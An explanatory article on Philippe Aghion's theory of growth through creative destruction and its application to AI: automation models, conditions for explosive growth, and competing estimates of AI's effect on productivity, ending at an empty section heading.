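# Philippe Aghion on AI, economic growth and France's AI strategy

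## Who is Philippe Aghion, and how does he fit AI into the theory of growth?

Philippe Aghion is a French economist who studies long-run growth, or why living standards in some countries keep rising for generations. Born in Paris in 1956, he took his doctorate at Harvard in 1987 and now teaches at the Collège de France, the business school INSEAD and the London School of Economics (LSE). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics jointly to him and Peter Howitt of Brown University, "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction". The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Aghion also co-chaired the French commission on AI that reported to President Emmanuel Macron in 2024, as the Associated Press noted in *Nobel Economics Prize Goes to 3 Researchers Explaining Innovation-Driven Growth* (2025).

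### Creative destruction

Creative destruction is growth through innovations that replace earlier ones and take away their owners' profits. Joseph Schumpeter described it in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* in 1942, and Aghion and Howitt gave it a mathematical form fifty years later. In their model, a firm that invents a better product patents it and sells it for more than it costs to make. The patent keeps imitators out, but if a rival invents something better still, the profit moves to the rival. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) likens this to firms pushing each other off the top of a ladder. Much of this happens even when overall growth is steady. In the United States, over ten per cent of companies go out of business every year, and about as many start up.

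A firm considering research therefore has to guess how long it would keep its lead. In the model, an innovation is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly chance that a rival displaces it. At an interest rate of 5%, an innovation that earns €10 million a year is worth €200 million if there are no rivals, and about €67 million if there is a 10% chance each year of losing the market. More research across the economy shortens the time each innovator leads, which weakens the incentive to do research, and the amount of research settles where these forces balance. The growth rate is the frequency of innovations times the size of each one (strictly, the logarithm of the improvement). One innovation per decade, each raising quality by 20%, gives growth of about 1.8% a year.

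The market may well produce too little research or too much. Innovators build on earlier innovators' knowledge without paying them for it, so society gains more from an innovation than its owner does, which is a case for subsidizing research. But a newcomer with a slightly better product can take all of the old firm's profit while adding little for anyone else. Economists call this business stealing, and it is a case against subsidies. Which effect is larger varies by market and by period.

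In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) put a further difficulty at the heart of the theory. Monopoly profits attract innovators, who can then spend those profits on keeping the next innovator out. He described regulating a market economy as largely a matter of managing this contradiction. It also shapes how he compares countries. In a lecture covered by LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026), he contrasted America, where new firms keep entering, with Europe, which has "the same incumbents".

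### Why two centuries of automation did not speed up growth

Aghion's best-known work on AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper with Jones and Jones that later became a book chapter. It treats AI as the latest stage of automation, a process that runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to the computer chip. Automation here means moving tasks, the units of work needed to make something, from people to machines. With this approach, economists can check a model against two hundred years of history. Its weakness is that it assumes AI will behave like earlier technologies, even though AI reaches into skilled and non-routine work that earlier machines did not do.

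History is a problem for the simplest model of automation, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998. People do each task until someone automates it, and from then on a unit of capital (machines and software) does the job of a unit of labour. Adding up the tasks gives

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital and L labour. The exponent α is the share of tasks that firms have automated, weighted by their importance, and it is also the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If technology improves at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). The division reflects a feedback loop: better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in new machines, and the machines raise output again. The loop gets stronger as machines do more of the work. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when α is one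 third and 3% when α is two thirds.

Automation should therefore have kept raising both growth and the capital share. Yet both stayed roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, even as tractors replaced horses and machines took over much of the factory floor. Stable growth rates and capital shares are among the regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961, now known as Kaldor's facts.

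Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offered one solution in 2016. In their model, researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one that, at least at first, only people can do. If the two happen at the same pace, the automated fraction of tasks, growth and the capital share all stay constant. Aghion and his co-authors explain in a later survey, *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, that the model has a self-correcting mechanism. Too much automation makes labour cheap, which makes it profitable to invent new tasks for people.

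In the model by Aghion and the two Joneses, workers' share of income can stay stable without any new tasks. The list of human tasks can shrink towards nothing while workers still collect most of the income, because the remaining tasks become expensive. Both mechanisms could operate at once, but they would fail under different conditions. Acemoglu and Restrepo's would stop protecting workers if AI could do new tasks as soon as anyone thought of them. The mechanism in Aghion's model would fail if machines turned out to be a good substitute for the remaining human work, or if they took it over too fast.

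### The model of automated production

The underlying idea is Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Activities whose productivity grows slowly tend to take a rising share of spending, and so they hold back the whole economy. Farming, for example, shrank to a very small share of GDP as it became far more productive, while many services improved slowly and took a larger share. Aghion and his colleagues write that growth depends less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

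Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In Zeira's model it is exactly one, so each task takes a fixed share of spending however cheap it gets, and every newly automated task permanently raises the capital share. Aghion and colleagues set it below one, which makes tasks complements, so the scarce ones limit output. For example, a hospital with instant laboratory results still needs someone to change the dressings.

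With that change, the production function becomes

Y = A·[β^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here β is the share of tasks that firms have automated, and ρ is a number below zero that sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Taking ρ = −1 gives an elasticity of one half and makes the arithmetic easy. Set technology and labour both at 1 and vary the rest:

| Tasks automated (β) | Machines (K) | Output | Capital share | Income of labour |
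| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.9 | 69% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 18 | 10.7 | 33% | 7.1 |
| 75% | unlimited | 16 | 0% | 16 |

Between the first row and the second, firms automate half of the tasks that people still did, without adding any machines. Output rises by about half and the capital share more than triples. Workers' income also falls in absolute terms, by about 40%.

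By the third row, machines have accumulated to four and a half times their earlier number, so each automated task yields four and a half times as much. But people don't want that much more of it without more of the human tasks too, so its price relative to a human task falls about twentyfold. Spending on automated tasks shrinks, and the capital share falls back to a third. Labour now does half as many tasks as it did at the start and earns nearly three times as much.

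Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between a rising β, which pushes the capital share up, and a rising stock of machines per worker, which pushes it down through prices. The ratio of the capital share to the labour share equals [β/(1−β)]^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ. The second term falls as K grows because ρ is negative.

The last row shows that even with infinitely many machines, output cannot rise above 16, because people still have to do a quarter of the tasks. If only half the tasks were automated, the limit would be 4. Automation matters in this model mainly because it raises this limit, while adding machines moves output closer to it.

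When tasks are complementary, automation acts like an improvement in labour rather than in capital, a result that surprised the authors. Between the first two rows, the automated share of tasks rises from half to three quarters. The four machines go from 8 units per task to 5.3, while workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and go from 2 units per task to 4. Automation relieves the bottleneck in human tasks by putting more labour on each one. This works only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. With four machines and one unit of labour, further automation stops helping once 80% of tasks are automated.

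### Three simulations

The outcome over decades depends on how fast β rises and on what else improves meanwhile. Aghion and colleagues simulate three cases, in all of which the economy invests a constant fraction of its output and automation is exogenous, meaning that the modellers choose its path and no firm in the model decides whether to automate. They made automation exogenous because the outcome of the race would otherwise depend on detailed assumptions about how research leads to automation, and they did not think anyone knew enough to make them. As a result, the temporary profits at the centre of Aghion's Nobel work play no part in this piece of the model.

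**Steady automation.** In the first simulation, no tasks are automated in year 0, and a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. The automated share, β, approaches 100% but never reaches it. Growth settles at a steady rate, 2% a year in the example, and the capital share rises from zero to about a third and stays there. A fixed number of workers concentrates on an exponentially shrinking set of tasks, so labour per task grows exponentially, which is enough to sustain growth across the economy.

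This striking result requires two conditions. First, automation must be the only kind of technical progress, with A held constant. That allows for more tractors but not better ones, an assumption the authors call too extreme. They can relax it if machines improve at exactly the rate that offsets capital being spread more thinly, but that coincidence would itself need explaining.

The second condition, which a footnote credits Restrepo with working out, is that automation must not be too fast compared with investment. With ρ still at −1, suppose the economy invests 24% of output and 6% of its machines wear out each year. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year then gives 2% growth and a capital share of one third. At 4% a year, the capital share is 58%. At 9% or more, it goes to 100% in the long run, because machines have become the scarce factor. The one-third figure is therefore a poor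 guide for anyone who expects AI to move through office work in a decade or two.

**A constant capital share with improving technology.** In the second simulation, A grows at 2% a year and β follows the path that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years, after which automation stops. Aghion and his coauthors call this a knife-edge case, since automation has to slow at just the right pace. Growth accelerates as β rises, because its rate equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital. If capital grows about as fast as output, 2% technical progress gives roughly 2.5% growth when machines do a fifth of the tasks and 4% when they do half. When technology improves as automation spreads, a model that produces Kaldor's stable capital share therefore tends to lose his stable growth rate.

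The third simulation alternates between thirty-year periods in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and thirty-year periods in which automation pauses. A grows at 0.4% a year throughout. Around year 100, the simulated economy has a high capital share and slow growth, like the United States in the years before the paper came out. Aghion and his co-authors rightly claim only a superficial resemblance. They also report that other parameter values produce a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that later rises where theirs falls. Because the model is this flexible, its fit with the American record is weak evidence that it describes the real cause.

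All three cases concern machines that help make goods and services. If machines also take over research, growth can be very different, and even explosive, as some futurists predict.

### Capital, labour and the record so far

If automation had been outpacing the forces that offset it, capital's share of income should have risen. Aghion and colleagues looked for this in American industry data running to the mid-2010s. The national capital share had been rising since at least 2000, and the share had also risen in farming, construction, chemicals, computers, cars, publishing, telecommunications, and wholesale and retail trade. The main exceptions were education, government and health, where the share was flat or rising slightly after a large fall between 1950 and 1980.

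So far this fits, but direct measures of automation fit less well. Carmakers bought more than 56% of the new industrial robots installed in 2014, while every other industry bought less than 12%. Yet across industries there was little correlation between the growth of robots and the change in the capital share from 2004 to 2014. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, using data for 1993 to 2007, also found no systematic link between robots and the division of income, but did find gains in labour productivity. Trends also differed between countries. In transport equipment, the capital share rose in the United States, France, Germany and Spain and fell in Italy and Britain. By 2014 it ranged from over 50% in the United States to around 20% in Britain.

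Robots are a narrow measure of automation, and software may have automated far more work. But the capital share may also have risen because unions weakened, industries became more concentrated, and firms widened the gap between prices and costs. Aghion himself has emphasized market power, which could raise the capital share without any tasks shifting from people to machines. In *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment*, he and his co-authors argue that information technology let a few "super-star" firms spread into more markets. Because those firms keep more of each sale as profit, their spread raised the average profit margin even though margins within firms showed no significant upward trend.

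Since then the labour share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures as labour compensation divided by the value of output, has fallen to new lows. According to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, the share in the nonfarm business sector fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, after spending most of the years since 2010 between 54% and 57%. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest on record, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell a further 0.7% in the third quarter, which would put the share at roughly 52.5%. By a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers'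 share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Kaldor's stable shares no longer describe the American economy, but it is much less clear that AI is the reason. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that labor's share of national income had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades before it began to decline in 2001, some twenty years before generative AI. The share fell by nearly one percentage point in the past year, compared with an average of somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year since 2001, but one year of a noisy series is weak evidence that the decline has sped up.

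In the model, the labour share falls when automation outpaces the supply of machines, as in the move from the first row of the table to the second. If that is what is happening, the share should recover as companies build up their capital, provided that automation doesn't keep accelerating. If market power is the cause, more machines will not bring the labour share back. Telling the two apart would require measuring β, the fraction of tasks machines already do, which Aghion and colleagues list as an open question in later slides on the paper.

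## Could AI make economic growth explode?

Research also consists of tasks, such as looking for papers, running experiments, analysing data and solving equations, and machines already do some of them. Aghion and colleagues therefore apply their task model to research as well as to goods. This makes the possible outcomes much more extreme, because better machines can then help to invent still better ones.

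### What happens when AI does research

An idea production function is an equation that says how researchers, machines and existing knowledge produce new knowledge. Theirs has the form

new ideas per year = A^φ · F(K, S)

where A is the stock of knowledge, K the stock of machines and S the number of researchers. F combines automated and human research tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so the scarcer input limits the result. The exponent φ measures whether past ideas make new ones easier to find. If φ is positive, discoveries help with later discoveries, as the microscope did in biology. If it is negative, people have already found the easy ideas and each new one takes more effort. Growth depends on new ideas relative to the existing stock, so whenever φ is below one, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth.

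If AI takes over some research tasks and automation then stops, growth speeds up for a while and then falls back to its old rate. Machines keep accumulating, so people become the bottleneck, and they concentrate on fewer tasks. With ρ at −1 (an elasticity of one half), raising the automated share of research tasks from 50% to 75% eventually has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. The level of knowledge ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of four if φ is zero and by about 60% if φ is −2.

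Continuing automation raises growth permanently. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, knowledge grows in the long run at

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ)

Here g_S is the growth in the number of researchers and g_C is the contribution of continuing automation, which at ρ = −1 is twice the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year. With φ at zero and 1% more researchers a year, knowledge grows by 1% a year. If AI also takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, knowledge grows by 3%. With φ at −2, the same change raises growth from a third of a per cent to 1%. With continuing automation, growth can continue with a fixed number of researchers, whereas in the older theory that this extends, it ultimately depended on a growing population to supply more of them.

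The fraction automated each year is an input to the model, although AI is itself a product of research. The economist Philip Trammell criticised this in an evaluation for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research. He noted that for some parameter values, growth explodes if research automation depends on technological progress.

### Four routes to an explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is physically impossible, but as Trammell points out, so is steady exponential growth forever. The types are still useful for describing how sharply growth would accelerate before something stopped it.

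Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Output becomes A·K, the level of technology times the stock of machines, so more machines bring proportionally more output and a shortage of workers no longer limits it. Suppose €3 of machines initially produces €1 of output a year, the economy invests 24% of output, 6% of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 2% a year. Output then grows by 4% a year at first. After 35 years technology has doubled and annual growth is 12%, and after another 35 years it is 28%.

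Full automation of research can give a Type II explosion. Ideas raise output, output pays for machines, and the machines produce more ideas. To show the logic, Aghion and colleagues let the stock of ideas stand in for the stock of machines, which makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to A^φ. If knowledge grows at rate g, then A^φ grows at rate φ·g, so faster growth also accelerates faster. Starting from g0, growth after t years is

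g0/(1 − φ·g0·t)

and knowledge becomes infinite after 1/(φ·g0) years. With g0 at 2% and φ at 0.5, that takes 100 years. Growth is only 4% after 50 years, but it reaches 8% after 75 and 20% after 90. The full version, with machines as a separate stock, also explodes whenever φ is above zero, though the date differs.

An explosion doesn't even require full automation if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. In that case

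Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α) and new ideas per year = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

and output becomes infinite in finite time if

[σ/(1−α)]·[β/(1−φ)] > 1

The symbol σ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. The symbol α is the automated share of goods tasks, and β is now the automated share of research tasks. The exponent λ on researchers does not affect the condition. The first bracket measures how strongly ideas lead to more machines, and the second measures how strongly machines lead to more ideas. If their product exceeds one, each round of feedback is larger than the one before.

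With σ = 1, α = 1/3 and φ = 0.5, growth explodes once machines do more than a third of research tasks. If φ is −2 instead, growth doesn't explode even when machines do all the research, because the product reaches only 0.5. But the first bracket rises without limit as machines take over the remaining goods tasks, so fully automating both goods production and research always produces a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the paper's headline result, and complained that the authors never quite stated it.

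He also found that the last step of the published proof was wrong and supplied a correct one, but the condition itself still holds. Charles Jones, one of Aghion's two co-authors, had long suspected that a cleaner proof existed, and in December 2025 he asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for one. ChatGPT replaced K and A with the powers K^(1−α) and A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation and makes the feedback between them easier to see. Jones wrote "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

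The last route starts with a superintelligence, an AI that improves its own performance at cognitive tasks. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, its intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, by the same mathematics as before. Output would explode too if production didn't require physical tasks, but Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that it does. For output to explode, the superintelligence would then also have to discover ways to raise productivity at physical tasks without limit.

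### What could prevent it

One obstacle is work that machines never learn to do. With an elasticity below one, any essential group of such tasks rules out infinite output. The gain could still be large. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider an economy where people must always do 5% of tasks, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through the night, while machines become infinitely productive at everything else. By their formula, output rises 20-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

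Ideas may also get harder to find, either because new researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier or because earlier researchers have already found the best ideas. AI might solve the first problem by absorbing far more knowledge than any person can. For the second, Aghion and colleagues compare researchers to fishermen, whom AI may help without changing "what is in the pond". Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2, a value from earlier research. At that value, automating research would not by itself make growth explode.

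Aghion has since questioned how far such estimates apply to the whole economy. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, he and his co-authors argued in 2025 that entrepreneurs can switch to new products when old ones become too hard to improve. Research on each existing product would then look less productive over time, while research across the economy kept producing ideas. The 2017 paper contains a similar conjecture, that AI might make ideas easier to find by opening up new product lines.

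Physical limits would remain even if AI did everything. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Economic growth did not accelerate as computers improved, which is some evidence that the hard-to-improve tasks matter more for growth.

At ρ = −1 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), each task contributes to 1/Y in proportion to its share of spending. If tasks that take 20% of spending become infinitely productive and other inputs stay fixed, 1/Y falls by 20%, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.8, a gain of only 25%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is about 10%.

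Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in that work raises output by nearly 20% if the elasticity is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, and more than triples output if it is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists know only roughly. The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next, and output would rise further if they moved into the remaining tasks.

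Seth Benzell, the other evaluator for The Unjournal, questioned the paper's assumption that people save a constant fraction of income, because the feedback loop depends on continued investment. In Benzell's own work, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and automation moves income from them to older owners of capital, who spend it. Investment can then fall enough to make later generations poorer. This seems a serious objection, though less so if the owners of AI companies reinvest most of their profits. Aghion and his co-authors replied that they agreed with all the points in both evaluations.

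### A model in which AI ends growth

The paper's appendix uses a model of creative destruction in which AI could end growth instead of making it explode. Innovation takes two steps in this model: a new general technology arrives, and then human researchers develop a product that uses it. AI speeds up the first step. In the limit, according to Aghion and colleagues, innovators expect rivals to replace them so quickly that nobody invests in the human step, and growth falls to zero. The innovation in the earlier example, which earns €10 million a year, would be worth less than €5 million if it lasted only six months on average.

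They add that growth can explode after all if AI can also do the second step. They also argue that if speeding up the first step costs money, nobody will pay to speed it up without limit, because the human research that would make it useful is disappearing. In a footnote, they weaken this second point by noting that AI might make the first step nearly free.

The published equations don't seem to support the extreme result. As the wait for a new technology shrinks to zero, the condition that determines how much research people do becomes the one in Aghion and Howitt's original model, where people can still find research worthwhile. In the equations, faster replacement lowers the return to research but need not reduce it to zero. The appendix is better evidence that creative destruction could slow AI-driven growth than that it could end that growth.

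### How quickly could growth accelerate?

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate when all this might happen. In their model, research produces automation, which fills the gap that Trammell identified. They first estimate from American history that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in private business's total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened.

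They then simulate two futures, both with an elasticity of 0.3:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of machines over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

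φ is −2 in the second column too, but each idea improves machines so much, on so many tasks, that the feedback overcomes the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

These results are fragile. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines were doing in each period. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated minimum lead of machines in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the model, growth explodes if the strength of its feedback exceeds one. That figure for private business was 1.40 in the January 2026 draft but 0.95 in the March version, which uses a lower elasticity. Both drafts predict a slow start but different eventual outcomes.

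In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement over AI and growth to these "weak links", the scarce tasks that limit output. Optimists also expect automation to come sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor writes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that, as of the summer of 2026, Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040, whereas the blogger expects at least 30%.

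The models also differ in which tasks AI automates first. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate research ahead of other work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat research sectors separately. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, because progress in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, but whether it will is disputed.

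The loop might also fail inside AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, computing power and data, and notes that higher output could relieve some of them by paying for more chips and data collection. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a subjective estimate of about 50% for the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for more chip production.

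Running more copies of an AI may be a poor substitute for a more capable one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the task model to AI research, with computing power in place of capital. It separates efficiency, the research output from each unit of computing power on automated tasks, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. A standard model without this distinction implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind the early GPT models. The paper rejects this as implausible. If the paper is right, greater efficiency would not produce an explosion unless AI also kept learning to do new research tasks.

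### What AI can do in research so far

By late 2026, AI had gone well beyond the proof ChatGPT produced for Jones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems.

AI is also speeding up research on AI itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI companies report faster internal research from using it, so some version of the feedback loop is already running. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of its leaders called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space, though interns usually work on questions that someone else has chosen.

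Choosing research questions may be harder to automate than finding proofs. An AI can try many approaches to a proof and discard the failures because a computer can check each one, but there is no automatic test for whether a question is worth asking. Jones (2026) similarly notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If choosing questions and judging results remain human tasks, the model implies that many more proofs will raise growth only modestly. If AI learns to do those tasks as well, the main remaining bottlenecks will be experiments, computing power and the physical economy.

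## How much growth does he expect from AI, and what happens to jobs?

Aghion expects AI to add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which is far from an explosion. Most of that figure comes from *AI and Growth*, a short note by Aghion and Bunel (2024) that estimates the effect first from history and then task by task.

### The comparison with electricity and IT

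The historical method assumes that AI will raise productivity about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were switching to electric motors. In the United States, productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as information technology (IT) spread. Aghion and Bunel use the differences, 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, as their range for AI's effect on annual productivity growth. They put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5% a year, so adding even the lower figure would more than double it.

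Both waves started well after the technology was invented. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The gains came about thirty years after the invention, once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor. Aghion and Bunel date modern AI to the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground on hand-written rules, so they expected its effects within a few years. If the thirty years are counted from the release of ChatGPT, the effects would come in the 2050s. Both waves also ended, and growth fell back to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in America. Aghion and Bunel expect growth to fall back again once the whole economy has adopted AI.

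This method is rough. It attributes the whole acceleration to the technology, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war. Bergeaud (2025), in *L'intelligence artificielle au service de l'innovation*, cites Paul David's much lower estimate that electrification added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth between 1920 and 1950. Economists also picked the two cases because they were revolutions, so they are little help in judging how likely AI is to be another.

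### Why Aghion and Acemoglu differ by a factor of ten

The task-based method comes from Daron Acemoglu:

gain in total factor productivity over ten years = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The share of tasks affected is the GDP-weighted share that AI could help with, multiplied by the fraction of those tasks where using it is profitable. The cost saving is the labour cost that AI saves, multiplied by labour's share of the cost.

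As Aghion and Bunel report his inputs, Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks and that using it pays in 23% of those, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. On these it saves 27% of the labour cost, and labour is 57% of the total cost, so the saving is 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and the labour share but change everything else:

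| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their range | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% | × 3.0 |
| Fraction where it pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% | × 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27–40% | × 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | none | × 1 |
| Extra growth per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 | × 9.7 |

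With their inputs, AI affects 30% of tasks and cuts the cost of each by 22.8%, which comes to 6.8% over the decade, or about 0.68% a year. They call this their median estimate, but it is one scenario that sets one input near the top of its range and another at the top. Using the midpoint of every range gives 0.43% a year.

About half of the disagreement, in proportional terms, is over how many tasks AI could help with. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up significantly. The 60% comes from an International Monetary Fund study, which looked at the abilities that jobs require and did not weight tasks by their share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the weighting would make little difference. That assumption was generous in 2024, but AI has since begun helping to solve open problems in mathematics, so Acemoglu's figure, which is based on the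 language models of 2023, is probably too low by now.

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the fraction to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80%. Adoption has been quick so far. According to Genre and Parpais, who analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026. They used it mainly in support functions, though, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only a few tasks.

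The cost saving is the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's inputs. They assume 40%, the average of three experiments that found productivity gains of 56% for programmers, 40% for analysts and about 25% for customer service staff. Acemoglu left out the programmers because the experiment covered too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel also treat a 40% productivity gain as a 40% cut in labour cost, but if workers produce 40% more per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by only 29%. A later review, cited in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, found average gains of 15–30% in real workplaces. Using those numbers instead of 40% gives growth of between 0.26 and 0.51 percentage points a year. The review covers older models than those of late 2026, so better models could raise the savings again.

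Acemoglu's figure looks too low because AI has become cheaper and more capable. Aghion and Bunel's figure is achievable, but reaching it would require larger savings than most workplaces had seen by early 2026.

### Other forecasts, and what the statistics show

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth use different measures of productivity. Labour productivity includes the effect of the extra machines that firms buy when technology improves, and total factor productivity does not. With a capital share of one third, an extra 0.68 points of total factor productivity growth eventually become about 1.0 point of labour productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel's historical range of 0.8 to 1.3 points is for labour productivity, so their two methods agree more closely than they seem to.

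Most other economists are also closer to Aghion than to Acemoglu. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, report Acemoglu's 2025 figure as 0.064 points. The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* puts the gain in total factor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, add up projections for 65 American industries and get up to 0.9 points. For labour productivity, another OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with large finance and IT sectors, such as the United States and Britain, and as little as half that in several others. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated a higher gain of 1.8 points a year from the models that existed in January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI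 Expected to Boost Annual Labor Productivity by 1.8%* (2026).

Baumol's cost disease, a major part of Aghion's theory, hardly matters for gains of this size. Filippucci and his co-authors find that its effect is small if consumers switch easily between industries' products or if workers and capital can move freely. Even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting the cost of 30% of tasks by 22.8% raises output by about 7%, the same result as the simple formula gives.

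The economist Diane Coyle raises a different objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She discusses Anthropic's scenarios for American growth, which run from 2.4% a year to an "extreme" 15.4% with 12% unemployment, and complains that nearly all such studies cover only supply and leave out what people would want the extra output for. Aghion and Bunel don't discuss that question either.

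Measured productivity has begun to rise, but it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI. In March 2026 The Economist estimated that generative AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to growth over the past year, by multiplying the working time people spend with it by the efficiency gain. It called this figure almost certainly too generous. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were not yet showing up in American aggregate data, but he changed his mind that same month after the data were revised sharply upward.

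Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) attribute half of the 1.2-point acceleration in American labour productivity growth between 2012–2017 and 2017–2024 to software and software research. That is 0.6 points, close to Aghion's number, but it includes all software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. According to ITIF, an American think tank, Tania Babina and colleagues found that firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity from 2018 to 2024. But well-run firms may both hire AI specialists and grow faster for other reasons.

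### The other 0.4 points

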